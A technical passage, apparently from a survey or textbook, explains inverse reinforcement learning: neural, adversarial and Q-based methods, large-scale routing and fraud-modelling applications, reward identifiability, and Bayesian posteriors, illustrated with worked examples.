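Even with a neural-network reward, the exact loop requires a table of all the states, known transition probabilities, and solving a new planning problem after every change in the weights. A robot arm with seven joints has seven angles and seven speeds. Dividing each into ten levels gives $10^{14}$ states, and nobody can write down the transition probabilities for every object the arm might touch. Researchers have therefore replaced parts of the loop with approximations, each of which has a drawback.

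### Neural-network rewards

In *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015) made the smallest change, replacing the linear reward with a neural network and keeping the rest of the loop.

One test used a grid of red and blue cells. A cell's reward was positive if exactly four of the nine cells in the block around it were blue, negative if exactly five were, and zero otherwise. No weighted sum of the nine colours produces this pattern. The network reconstructed the reward accurately from 128 demonstrations, although 30 per cent of the demonstrator's actions were random. A rival method based on Gaussian processes, which assume that similar inputs have similar rewards, predicted the wrong rewards for colour patterns that were not in its training data. On an easier benchmark, it needed fewer demonstrations than the network.

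The value iteration that Wulfmeier and his co-authors published averages over next states, so it keeps the causal correction. But it still needs a table of values, known transitions and repeated planning. The test grids were also small.

### Guided cost learning

The gradient has two parts, the demonstrator's average and the model's average. The second is the expensive one, because it requires the model's policy. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, estimate it from trajectories that a robot produces by acting, so they need neither a table nor transition probabilities. The trajectories come from some other distribution $q$, and each gets an importance weight to correct for this:

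$$w(\tau) = \frac{\exp R(\tau)}{q(\tau)}.$$

The numerator is the path model's unnormalised probability for the trajectory. Dividing by $q(\tau)$ corrects for trajectories that the sampler produces too often or too rarely.

Suppose the program starts with a market weight of zero for the driver who passes the market on one trip in four. The model gives each of the three possible trips a probability of 1/3. A sampler that tosses a coin at each junction produces them in the proportions 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so their sample weights are 2, 4 and 4. In 100 sampled trips, each kind has a total weight of about 100, and the weighted share of market trips is the correct 1/3. Without the division by $q$, the program would estimate 1/4. This matches the demonstrations, so the program would stop at a market weight of zero instead of going on to −0.41. Some earlier methods left out the division, and Finn and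 colleagues show that they fail to recover good rewards as a result.

Weighting works badly when the sampler rarely produces trajectories that are likely under the model. If only one sampled trip in 1,000 passes the market, a third of the total weight rests on that trip, and a run that misses it gives an estimate of zero. Guided cost learning therefore improves the sampler as it goes. After each change in the reward, a few steps of reinforcement learning move $q$ towards trajectories with high reward and high entropy. The sampler doesn't have to become optimal, because the weights correct for the remaining mismatch with the model. Finn and colleagues also had to add demonstrations to small batches of samples. Without them, the objective often grew without bound, because the program could keep raising the reward in places that only the demonstrator visited.

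A robot used the method to learn two tasks from 25 to 30 human demonstrations each. In the first, placing a plate in a rack, it succeeded every time, whereas a hand-written cost function made it so rough that it cracked a plate. The second task was to pour almonds into a cup whose position had changed since the demonstrations. The policy that the robot learned alongside the reward succeeded in 84.7 per cent of trials. A new policy trained on the finished reward succeeded in 34 per cent.

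Finn and colleagues acknowledge that the reward explained the demonstrations only locally. They suggest that for such tasks one can keep the policy and discard the cost function. This is sensible for a task like pouring almonds, but it gives up the reward that IRL is supposed to find.

The method also drops the causal correction and uses the 2008 path formula, which Gleave and Toyer consider well founded only when transitions are deterministic. Sampling more trajectories does not fix this, so the method would still find no finite $w$ for a walker who takes the safe path nine times in ten.

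### Adversarial IRL

Weights for whole trajectories vary a great deal, which makes learning unstable. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, judge single state-action pairs instead. Their program trains a classifier, called the discriminator, to tell the demonstrator's pairs from those of its own policy $\pi$. The discriminator's probability that a pair came from the demonstrator has a fixed form:

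$$D(s,a) = \frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a) + \pi(a \mid s)},$$

where $f$ is a neural network. The program alternates between improving the discriminator and training the policy to fool it. The policy's reward is $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which simplifies to $f(s,a) - \log \pi(a \mid s)$. Summed over a trajectory, this is the return under $f$ plus an entropy bonus, as in MCE IRL.

If training succeeds, the policy matches the demonstrator and the best discriminator can only answer 1/2. That requires $\exp f(s,a)$ to equal the demonstrator's probability of the action, so

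$$f(s,a) = \log \pi_E(a \mid s) = Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a) - V^{\text{soft}}(s),$$

where $\pi_E$ is the demonstrator's policy. The right-hand side is the soft advantage, the amount by which an action's soft Q differs from the soft value of the state. It already includes the consequences of the action in the environment where the demonstrations took place, so it is not the reward itself.

For the walker, $f$ is −0.11 for "safe" and −2.30 for "shortcut". If somebody builds a bridge over the ditch, both paths always reach the goal, and an observer who had learned the ditch's reward would predict an even choice. A program that optimises $f$ with an entropy bonus would still take the safe path nine times in ten, because $f$ has no term for the ditch.

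Fu and colleagues try to separate the two by building $f$ from a reward $g(s)$ that depends only on the state and a second function that absorbs the value of future states. They prove that $g$ equals the true reward up to a constant if the true reward also depends only on the state, transitions are deterministic, and the states are linked closely enough. Fu and colleagues say the last condition holds in all their test environments, but Gleave and Toyer could not determine whether standard benchmarks satisfy it. The argument that $f$ becomes the soft advantage does not need deterministic transitions. Both results describe the optimum but do not show that training reaches it.

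Fu and colleagues disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot after it had learned to run. With a new policy trained on the state-only reward, the robot crawled forwards on its remaining legs and scored 130, against 316 with a policy trained on the true reward. With a policy from an imitation method that learns no usable reward, it failed to move forwards. Rewards that also depended on the action did not transfer.

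Restricting the reward to depend only on the state can worsen imitation when the environment stays the same. On a simulated running task called Half-Cheetah, the state-only version scored 892, while the unrestricted version, which has no guarantee of recovering the reward, scored 1,840, slightly above the demonstrator's 1,811.

### IQ-Learn

Adversarial training is often unstable because the reward and the policy keep changing in response to each other. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, avoid this by learning a single function, the soft Q. The policy is its softmax, so there is no planning problem left to solve. The reward comes from rearranging the soft Q equation:

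$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\,\log\sum_{a'}\exp Q(s',a').$$

In the example with two doors, the door to the ten-exit room has a soft Q of 3.30. The room has a soft value of $1 + \ln 10$, also 3.30, so the reward for walking through the door is correctly 0. For a finite set of states and actions, Garg and colleagues prove that their objective is concave in $Q$ and has a unique maximum.

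The uniqueness of the reward estimate depends on a penalty that the analyst chooses. Behaviour determines only the differences between soft Q-values within a state, so many rewards are consistent with it. The penalty selects one of them, for example by discouraging large squared rewards.

IQ-Learn averages over next states, which preserves the causal correction. In practice, a program without the transition probabilities must use the recorded next state instead. With a squared penalty, chance in the transitions then affects the result again, because the average of the squares is larger than the square of the average.

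Garg and colleagues report scores on Atari games three to seven times as high as those of earlier imitation methods. They also find a high correlation between the learned and true rewards, and conclude that the method is suitable for IRL. But correlation is unaffected by a reward's scale and zero point, and both can matter when a machine has to weigh one reward against another.

### Episodes that end early

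Many simulated tasks end when a robot falls over or a car reaches its destination. Gleave and Toyer warn that IRL programs often treat these episodes as just shorter than the others, which is equivalent to assuming zero reward after the episode ends.

Suppose a commuter can take 10 or 30 minutes to get to work, and each minute of travel has a reward of −1. The short route is better. If the record always lasts 30 minutes, including any time at the office, adding 2 to every minute's reward raises both totals by 60, so the short route is still better. But if the record stops on arrival, adding 2 makes the long route better, because each minute of travel is now worth +1 and the long route has more of them.

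Some network designs can produce only positive rewards, and others only negative ones. Rewards that are always positive encourage agents to keep the episode going, whatever the demonstrations contain. Gleave and Toyer cite a finding by Kostrikov and colleagues that a constant positive reward is enough to produce seemingly competent behaviour in Hopper, a simulated robot task. A good score in Hopper is therefore weak evidence that the program learned anything from the demonstrator.

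The remedy is to add a final state that lasts forever and learn its reward too. The original adversarial IRL cannot do this because it leaves the final state out of the training data. Gleave and Toyer recommend comparing algorithms on tasks of fixed length. Records of different lengths also cause problems in the exact loop. In *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020) found that existing programs only approximated the expected visits. Their exact algorithm handles records of varying length and learned better rewards.

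### From taxis to Google Maps

The Pittsburgh taxi study led to Ziebart's thesis. Fifteen years after that study, *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) applied the same idea to a road network with 200 million states, more than 600 times as many as in the taxi study. It used 110 million routes for training.

They kept the planning step but reduced the computation it needed. They divided the world into regions with separate rewards, merged road segments that offer no choice, and started soft value iteration from the value of the best route to the destination, which a standard shortest-path algorithm finds quickly. They also shortened the iteration by computing a driver's soft Q from all the routes over the next $H$ road segments and only the best route after that. With $H = 1$ this is the optimal-Q model, and with $H$ infinite it is the soft-Q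 model. With $H = 10$, the method gave the most accurate routes in their tests and trained 70 per cent faster than the full soft-Q version.

The table shows how often the top-ranked route exactly matched the traveller's route in nine test cities. An average car trip had about 100 road segments, and all of them had to match.

| Method | Cars | Two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3% | 45.1% |
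| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Soft Q, linear reward | 45.2% | 49.1% |
| Optimal Q, largest reward model | 49.9% | 55.5% |
| Soft Q, largest reward model | 50.1% | 54.9% |
| Limited horizon, largest reward model | 50.3% | 55.6% |

For driving worldwide, the limited-horizon method raised the match rate from 42.8 per cent with hand-tuned penalties to 49.6 per cent. There were no worldwide data for two-wheelers. The choice between the optimal Q and the soft Q made little difference, as in Pittsburgh, and a richer reward mattered much more. The limited-horizon method's lead over the next-best method could be due to chance, with p-values of 0.051 for cars and 0.122 for two-wheelers. These results, like the taxi results, cannot test the causal correction.

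The full soft-Q version had another difficulty at this scale, because its values diverged when the rewards of road segments came close to zero, as they did for the walker circling the square. Barnes and colleagues prove exactly when the values diverge, and that a finite $H$ prevents it.

The largest reward model has 360 million parameters, including one for every road segment, and some of them do not describe what drivers want. In Nottingham, the map listed a segment as private property because of a gate that is never closed. The program gave the segment a large positive reward, which cancelled the mistaken penalty. That reward would become wrong as soon as somebody fixed the map.

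Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that their method learns some rewards that do not reflect travellers' real preferences. The demonstrations also came from people using turn-by-turn navigation, so they probably reflect the app's suggestions as well as the drivers' preferences. Neither problem makes the routes worse for travellers. However, a match rate measures how well a reward predicts the routes people take, and a reward can predict them well for reasons unrelated to people's preferences.

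### Payment fraud

In *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, He, Han and colleagues (2026) applied inverse reinforcement learning to fraud, using 26 million payments from Ant International, a payment company. They learned a linear reward from fraudsters' sequences of payments by matching features, then used it to train a policy that chooses each next payment from 64 candidates. The policy generated artificial fraud on which the company could train its detectors.

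In a 30-day trial on live payments, the company measured the share of all fraud that fell within the 2 per cent of payments a detector ranked riskiest. This share rose from 40.7 to 43.9 per cent for one detector and from 41.8 to 44.6 per cent for another. The system caught 393 additional fraudulent payments, worth about $9,700. In tests on past data, the artificial fraud improved the company's main detector, whereas examples from a policy that simply copied fraudsters' actions slightly reduced the share of fraud it caught. Two of the four detectors in those tests caught slightly less fraud with the artificial fraud than without it.

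The learned reward favours retrying the same amount after a refusal, switching cards and leaving little time between attempts. These are tactics the fraudster uses to reach a goal, presumably money. Fraudsters change cards because the bank has just refused the last one. If the company began blocking the device instead of the card, they would have reason to change devices, but a policy trained on the old reward would keep changing cards.

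## What demonstrations cannot determine

A larger sample of payments would not show whether fraudsters enjoy switching cards or only find it useful. Suppose an observer has unlimited demonstrations from someone who follows the soft-Q model exactly, and also knows the transition probabilities, the discount factor and beta. The observer then knows the demonstrator's policy $\pi$ but still cannot determine the reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which rewards remain possible.

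### The compatible rewards

The compatible rewards are all those under which the model predicts exactly the policy $\pi$. They are

$$r(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a\mid s) + f(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,f(s'),$$

where $f$ can be any function that gives each state a number.

The proof takes a few lines. Suppose first that some reward $r$ produces $\pi$. A soft-Q policy satisfies $\pi(a\mid s) = \exp(\beta[Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a) - V^{\text{soft}}(s)])$. Taking logarithms and writing out the soft Q gives

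$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\pi(a\mid s) = r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^{\text{soft}}(s') - V^{\text{soft}}(s),$$

which rearranges to the formula with $f = V^{\text{soft}}$.

Conversely, any $f$ defines a reward $r$ through the formula. If $f$ were the soft value for this reward, the soft Q of each action would be $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\pi(a\mid s) + f(s)$. The soft maximum of these Q-values is $f(s)$, because the probabilities add up to 1, so $f$ satisfies the soft Q equations. These equations have only one solution when $\gamma$ is below 1, so $f$ is the soft value, and the softmax over the Q-values is $\pi$.

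The function $f$ is therefore the demonstrator's soft value function, and it cannot be inferred from behaviour. Cao and colleagues also count the unknowns in a reward, which has $|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|$ entries if there are $|\mathcal{S}|$ states and $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions in each. The policy fixes $|\mathcal{S}|(|\mathcal{A}|-1)$ of these entries, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1, and one number per state stays free. If each of the 900,000 moves on the Pittsburgh road network had its own reward, perfect knowledge of the drivers' policy would leave about 300,000 numbers undetermined.

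The terms in $f$ cancel along a trajectory, leaving only $f(s_0)$. Entering a state $s'$ subtracts $\gamma f(s')$ from the reward, and the next step adds $f(s')$, which equals the amount subtracted once it is discounted. Since $f(s_0)$ is the same for every trajectory from the starting state $s_0$, it can't influence any choice.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described this change of reward in 1999 and called it potential shaping. It adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward of each transition, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state and corresponds to $-f$. An analyst can include such a term in a model by accident. Suppose an undiscounted model of taxi drivers has a feature that measures how many metres closer to the destination each move brings the car. Over a completed trip, this feature adds up to the starting distance from the destination, whatever route the driver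 takes. The analyst therefore cannot determine its weight from any number of recorded trips.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* proves that demonstrations from a softmax policy leave exactly the same changes of reward undetected whether the policy uses the optimal Q-function or the soft Q-function. A perfect demonstrator would leave more undetected, because only the softmax policy's action probabilities show how much better one action is than another.

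The ambiguity is harmless for some purposes, such as outperforming the demonstrator in the same environment. Skalse and Abate prove that, in a fixed environment, potential shaping and multiplication by a positive number never change which of two policies has the higher expected return. All compatible rewards therefore rank policies identically in that environment.

### The log of the policy

Setting $f$ to zero gives the reward $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\pi(a\mid s)$, which is fully compatible with the demonstrations but only restates the behaviour. Under this reward, the soft value is zero in every state, whatever the discount factor and wherever the actions lead, so a demonstrator would keep the same policy even if the environment's transitions changed completely.

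*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that feature matching over rewards of this form is equivalent to fitting a policy directly by maximum likelihood. This holds even for a finite record with random transitions, because the soft value is zero and the randomness therefore has no effect. A program that searches a very flexible class of rewards can thus end up copying the demonstrator's actions, with more work than fitting the policy directly. The unrestricted version of adversarial IRL converges to this reward if its training succeeds.

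### What stays unknown about the walker

The shortcut example has seemed to have a definite answer because it fixes several quantities in advance. Let the goal's reward be an unknown $g$ instead of 1. The safe path is then better than the shortcut by $(g+w)/2$, and a walker who takes it nine times in ten reveals only that

$$g + w = 2\ln 9 \approx 4.39.$$

The ditch is 4.39 units worse than the goal, but both could be pleasant or both unpleasant. This makes no difference to the walker's choice at the fork, but it matters if the walker can also stay at home for a reward of 0. The model then predicts that the walker stays at home 25 per cent of the time if the goal's reward, $g$, is 1, and 87 per cent of the time if $g$ is −2.

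Beta causes a similar problem, because the record determines only the product $\beta(g+w)$. With $g$ set back to 1, the estimate of $w$ is 3.39 if beta is 1, but 1.20 if beta is 2 and 7.79 if beta is 0.5. A careful walker who slightly dislikes the ditch can behave identically to a careless one who dreads it. If beta could be any positive number, $w$ could be anything above −1, and the observer would know only that the ditch is worse than the goal.

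One way to measure beta is to watch a choice between outcomes whose rewards are already known. If the walker can choose freely between the goal and something worth 0, they will pick the goal 73 per cent of the time at a beta of 1 and 88 per cent at a beta of 2. This calibration works only if the walker is as careful in this choice as in the demonstrations. More data of the same kind cannot test that assumption, which is part of the model of the demonstrator.

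Demonstrations also do not constrain the reward in states that the demonstrator cannot reach. Suppose a locked gate next to the fork leads to an orchard. Every reward for the orchard is compatible with the record, so if somebody unlocks the gate, the observer has no basis for predicting whether the walker will go in. A softmax demonstrator eventually tries everything reachable, so unlimited data would leave only the rewards of unreachable places undetermined. A real record is finite, and Gleave and Toyer warn that rewards consistent with it may imply different optimal policies in states that the demonstrations never covered.

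### Which reward gradient ascent returns

MCE IRL nevertheless returns a single reward. Gradient ascent never moves the weights in a direction that leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged, so their component in that direction keeps its initial value.

At the fork, the gradients for $g$ and $w$ are equal, so each update changes both by the same amount and $g - w$ stays constant. The table shows where gradient ascent ends for different starting values, with $\beta = 1$.

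| Starting $g$ | Starting $w$ | Final $g$ | Final $w$ | Chance of "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 90% |
| 1 | 0 | 2.70 | 1.70 | 90% |
| 5 | 0 | 4.70 | −0.30 | 90% |
| 0 | 5 | −0.30 | 4.70 | 90% |

The rewards in every row fit the demonstrations perfectly, even though the ditch has a positive reward in the third row and the goal has a negative one in the fourth.

With a regulariser, the estimate no longer depends on the starting point, but it depends instead on which penalty the analyst prefers. A very weak penalty on $g^2 + w^2$ gives the first row wherever the program starts, and one on $(g-1)^2 + w^2$ gives the second.

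Matching raw feature totals can be worse when transitions involve chance. Chance outcomes in the demonstrations can then give the objective a constant slope along a direction of the weights that does not affect behaviour, so the weights drift in that direction indefinitely without changing any prediction.

Cao and colleagues ran an experiment with 10 states, 5 actions and a randomly generated reward. They gave a program the exact policy and transition probabilities, so there was no sampling error, and ran it from six random starting points. All six runs reproduced the policy almost perfectly, but none recovered the true reward, because the policy places only 40 independent constraints on the reward's 50 entries.

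Comparing such results entry by entry can be misleading, because two rewards may differ greatly and still be equivalent. Skalse and Abate point out that the opposite also happens: a tiny reward and its negative are numerically close but rank policies in opposite orders. They therefore standardise rewards before comparing them. One method is to choose any reference policy, compute its value $V$ under the reward in question, and replace the reward with

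$$r(s,a) - V(s) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

Potential shaping changes the reward and adds a function $f$ of the state to $V$, but the two changes cancel in the advantage. Dividing the advantage by its size then removes differences of scale. An analyst can compare the results from two runs to check whether they disagree about anything that matters in the environment where the demonstrations took place.

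### When the transitions change

People often want a reward so that they can use it somewhere else, and there the choice of $f$ starts to matter. The deposit and the refund cancel only if the program computed the average deposit with the right transition probabilities. If these change from $P$ to $P'$ while the learned reward stays the same, the mismatch acts as an extra reward of

$$\gamma\sum_{s'}\big[P'(s'\mid s,a) - P(s'\mid s,a)\big]\,f(s').$$

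Potential shaping preserves the optimal policy in every environment if the shaping term depends on the state the agent actually enters. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, the shaping term is instead an average over the original environment's transitions, so it may change the optimal policy when those transitions change.

The walker may also like or dislike the shortcut itself, apart from the ditch, perhaps because it has a fine view or is muddy. In the table, the goal has a reward of 1 and the safe path has a reward of 0. Each row fits a walker who takes the safe path nine times in ten when the risk of falling is one half. The last two columns show what the model predicts if somebody bridges the ditch, or if the shortcut deteriorates until a fall is certain.

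| Reward for taking the shortcut | Reward for the ditch | "Safe" at the old risk | "Safe" with a bridge | "Safe" if a fall is certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.39 | 90% | 50% | 99% |
| −1.70 | 0 | 90% | 85% | 94% |
| −2.20 | 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | −13.39 | 90% | 0.7% | almost 100% |

In the third row, the ditch is as good as the goal and the walker only dislikes the path, so the predictions never change. Using the log of the policy as the reward gives the same predictions. In the fourth row, the walker strongly likes the path and is very afraid of the ditch. By choosing other values, an observer could justify any prediction about the bridge, from the walker almost never taking the safe path to almost always taking it.

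The first row looks natural because people usually mind ditches more than paths. That judgement comes from the observer's general knowledge, and no number of walks past the unbridged ditch would confirm it.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* proves a stronger result for rewards that may also depend on the next state. For every state and action whose transition probabilities have changed, the expected reward in the new environment can be any number. For example, adding 100 to the reward for reaching the goal by the shortcut and subtracting 100 from the reward for falling leaves the average unchanged while both outcomes are equally likely. With the bridge, only the added 100 remains. The paper gives robots trained in simulation as a practical example, because a simulator's dynamics never quite match the real ones. If rewards depend only on the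 state and action, slightly wrong transition probabilities have little effect unless $f$ is large.

### Demonstrations from a second environment

The same dependence on transitions can help an observer who sees the walker before and after someone builds the bridge. If the shortcut has its own reward $m$ and the risk of falling is $q$, the log-odds of "safe" are $q(g+w) - m$. Before the bridge, $q$ is one half and the log-odds are 2.20. With the bridge, $q$ is zero and the log-odds are $-m$. If the walker now takes each path equally often, $m$ is zero and the ditch is 4.39 worse than the goal. If the walker still takes the safe path 85 per cent of the time, $m$ is −1.70 and the ditch is only 1 worse than the goal.

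Cao and colleagues prove a general version. Two demonstrators have the same reward but different transition probabilities, discount factors or both. Each policy gives its own formula for the reward, with its own unknown $f$, and setting the two formulas equal produces $|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|$ equations for $2|\mathcal{S}|$ unknowns. The reward is then determined up to a constant if the pair of environments is "value-distinguishing". This means that

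$$h_1(s) - \gamma_1\sum_{s'}P_1(s'\mid s,a)\,h_1(s') = h_2(s) - \gamma_2\sum_{s'}P_2(s'\mid s,a)\,h_2(s')$$

can hold for every state and action only if $h_1$ or $h_2$ is constant. The equations may also have no solution. In that case the two demonstrators do not share a reward, or the model is wrong, so a second environment also provides a test of the assumptions.

The condition can fail even when the environments differ. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the reward stays ambiguous if shaping it one way in the first environment and another way in the second gives the same new reward. An extreme case is a raft that drifts with the current regardless of what its passenger does. Changing the current or the passenger's patience then reveals nothing about which places the passenger likes.

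Environments that are too similar are a practical problem because, as Cao and colleagues note, they make the equations sensitive to small errors. The observer computes $g+w$ from the difference between the walker's log-odds at two risks. With risks of 0.5 and 0, an error in that difference produces an error twice as large in $g+w$. With risks of 0.5 and 0.4, the resulting error is ten times as large.

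A different discount factor can serve the same purpose as different transitions. An impatient walker minds the mud underfoot as much as a patient one but cares less about a ditch further along. When Cao and colleagues added a second policy to their experiment, with a discount factor of 0.25 instead of 0.95, all six runs recovered the true reward up to a constant and a small numerical error. They also prove that two discount factors are always enough when the dynamics are linear, the noise is Gaussian and the reward is quadratic. This remedy is hard to apply outside a simulation, because the observer needs two people who want the same things and must know how patient each is. Watching one person before and after a change in the environment seems more realistic.

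Another option is to ask people which behaviour they prefer. The walker, for example, could say whether a muddy path is worse than a ditch. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* considers people who compare short stretches of behaviour, including a single step against no step. If their errors follow a softmax with a known beta, unlimited comparisons determine the reward of every possible transition. Comparisons of only complete trajectories from a fixed start are less informative because, like demonstrations, they cannot detect potential shaping.

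### Restricting the reward

An observer with a single environment can rule out some rewards in advance by assumption. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* assumes that the reward does not change over time and that the task has a finite horizon. The demonstrator's policy then changes as the end of the task approaches, which has a similar effect to watching demonstrators with different discount factors.

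If transitions are deterministic and the starting state is fixed, an observer can infer all differences in return between trajectories from how often each trajectory occurs. The observer needs sufficiently varied trajectories to infer the rewards of individual actions from these returns.

In a maze laid out like a chessboard, suppose every move takes a mouse from a white square to a black one or back. All trajectories of a given length from the same start then include the same number of white squares. Adding 10 to the reward of every white square changes all their returns equally, so demonstrations cannot reveal the change. Letting the mouse stay where it is breaks this pattern. The paper proves that one square where it can stay is enough if the mouse can get from any square to any other and the horizon is long enough. It advises experimenters to design mazes that meet these conditions.

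The result does not always hold when transitions are random. For example, if the next state is completely random whatever the demonstrator does, a reward of 10 for one of the states has no effect on behaviour. Cao and colleagues extended the theorem to cases where the demonstrator has enough control over the next state. In every state, there must be as many actions with linearly independent next-state probabilities as there are possible next states. The observer must also know the reward at the end of the task.

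Another common restriction is to let the reward depend only on the state, as Fu and colleagues did to make their learned rewards transferable. Cao and colleagues found that the published conditions for this were imprecise and, on some readings, insufficient. In their correction, two states are linked if a single state has actions that can lead to either of them. With deterministic transitions, or the same degree of control as before, the reward is determined up to a constant exactly when chains of these links connect all the states.

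Many policies are not compatible with any state-only reward, so an observer can sometimes discover that the restriction is wrong. This check fails at the walker's fork. Suppose the walker dislikes the mud by 1.70 and the ditch has a reward of 0. An observer who allows rewards only for the goal and the ditch, and fixes the goal at 1, still fits the record perfectly. But the observer estimates $w$ as 3.39 and predicts 50 per cent for the bridge, when the true figure is 85 per cent.

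### Choosing a representative

If nothing justifies a restriction, an analyst can still adopt a rule for picking one compatible reward. In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) choose the $f$ that minimizes the average squared reward, weighting each state-action pair by how often the demonstrator visits it in the long run. Exactly one reward satisfies this rule, and they call it the canonical least-squares reward.

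The method first estimates the policy from the demonstrations and then computes the corresponding reward. Because the target is well defined, it is possible to prove how fast the estimate improves. If the true policy belongs to a suitable class of fixed complexity, the squared error falls roughly in proportion to $1/N$ for $N$ recorded steps. Analysts who follow the rule will also agree with each other, given enough data.

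This error is the distance to the canonical reward, which may be far from the demonstrator's own. The least-squares step selects a representative from the compatible rewards, as the paper's introduction states. The abstract less carefully describes the method as resolving the ambiguity. Skalse and Abate show that every weighting of the squares has its own unique smallest reward, so a different weighting would give a different representative.

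For the walker's single trip, the rule assigns rewards of −1.34 to taking the shortcut, −1.34 to the ditch, 0.15 to the safe path and 0.07 to the goal. It puts the large values where the walker rarely goes because they add little to the average there. This splits the penalty equally between the mud and the ditch, although nothing in the walker's behaviour supports an equal split. With the bridge in place, the model would predict that the walker takes the safe path 82 per cent of the time.

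## Computing a posterior over rewards

Choosing the compatible reward with the smallest sum of squares is a convention. Bayesian IRL avoids this choice by computing a posterior over all the rewards.

Some texts describe maximum entropy IRL as finding a distribution over reward functions. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) do so in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, and Arora and Doshi use similar words in their survey, but both texts then present a distribution over trajectories instead. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) correctly states that the entropy principle selects a distribution over trajectories and that gradient ascent then finds one vector of reward weights.

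For the walker, maximum causal entropy gives a distribution over two actions, 90 per cent "safe" and 10 per cent "shortcut", and a single value of $w$, 3.39. The 10 per cent is how often the walker takes the shortcut, and it doesn't measure how sure the observer should be about the ditch. A thousand records in the same proportions would give the same distribution and the same $w$.

An analyst can still compute a posterior with MCE IRL by combining its likelihood with a prior. Most Bayesian work instead uses a softmax over the optimal Q-values, but the two likelihoods are identical at the walker's fork.

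### The posterior for the ditch

The posterior probability of a reward $r$ given demonstrations $\mathcal{D}$ is

$$P(r \mid \mathcal{D}) = \frac{P(\mathcal{D} \mid r)\,P(r)}{P(\mathcal{D})},$$

where $P(r)$ is the prior and $P(\mathcal{D})$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the transition probabilities are known, they appear in both the numerator and the denominator and cancel.

Suppose the observer starts out thinking that every $w$ between 0 and 20 is equally plausible. Write $p(w)$ for the probability of "safe". After nine safe choices and one shortcut, the posterior density of $w$ is proportional to $p(w)^9\,(1-p(w))$. Because $p$ changes with $w$ at the rate $p(1-p)/2$, the integral has a simple form:

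$$P(w \le x \mid \mathcal{D}) = \frac{p(x)^9 - p(0)^9}{p(20)^9 - p(0)^9}.$$

The posterior median is 4.1 and the mean is 4.5. The 90 per cent interval, with 5 per cent of the probability on each side, runs from 1.0 to 9.3. The mode, or highest point, is the maximum-likelihood estimate of 3.39, because the prior is flat. The ditch has a 62 per cent chance of being worse than that estimate.

The posterior has a long upper tail because ten observations can hardly distinguish one severe ditch from another, although they are strong evidence against a harmless one. A walker with a $w$ of 8 takes the safe path 98.9 per cent of the time, and one with a $w$ of 12 takes it 99.8 per cent.

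If the observer must report one number, the best choice depends on how errors are penalised. Ramachandran and Amir note that the posterior mean minimises the expected squared error and the median minimises the expected absolute error. They also prove that Ng and Russell's algorithm from 2000 returns the posterior mode under a Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero, if the demonstrator's policy is optimal and fully known. Ng and Russell did not present their algorithm as Bayesian.

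Ramachandran and Amir prefer the mean to the mode because IRL posteriors typically have several peaks, but the mean can be unrepresentative too. In their four-state example, a high reward in any one of three states explains the behaviour. If these explanations are equally probable, the mean assigns a moderate reward to all three states and matches none of the explanations, though it may still be a sensible basis for acting.

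### A cheaper approximation

Gradient ascent can provide a rough posterior with little extra computation. A smooth log-posterior resembles a parabola near its peak, and the logarithm of a normal density is exactly a parabola. The analyst therefore centres a normal distribution on the estimate and sets its variance to 1 divided by the curvature of the log-posterior there.

For the walker, the curvature is $10 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 / 4 = 0.225$, so the standard deviation is 2.1 and the 90 per cent interval runs from −0.1 to 6.9. The lower end is outside the prior's range. The approximation gives a 5 per cent chance that $w$ is above 6.9, but the exact figure is 16 per cent. A symmetric distribution cannot represent the long tail, so it understates the chance of a very bad ditch.

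The approximation improves with more data. If the walker takes the safe path on 90 trips out of 100, the approximate interval is 2.3 to 4.5, and the exact interval is 2.4 to 4.7. The approximation doesn't work if all ten choices are safe, because the likelihood then has no peak.

### What the prior contributes

The table shows how much the answer depends on the prior. The fourth row uses a prior that is flat over the probability of "safe" instead of over $w$, within the same limits.

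| Record | Prior | Median of $w$ | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine safe, one shortcut | $w$ flat from 0 to 20 | 4.1 | 1.0 to 9.3 |
| Ten safe | $w$ flat from 0 to 20 | 12.3 | 4.2 to 19.2 |
| Ten safe | $w$ flat from 0 to 40 | 22.3 | 5.8 to 38.2 |
| Nine safe, one shortcut | Chance of "safe" flat | 2.6 | 0.5 to 5.8 |

With one shortcut in the record, raising the upper limit on $w$ from 20 to 40 barely changes the posterior. When the record contains ten safe choices and no shortcuts, the upper end of the interval depends almost entirely on the limit the analyst picked. Without a limit, the posterior then does not exist, because the density does not fall as $w$ grows and so cannot integrate to 1. The ten safe choices still make a $w$ below 4 improbable under either limit.

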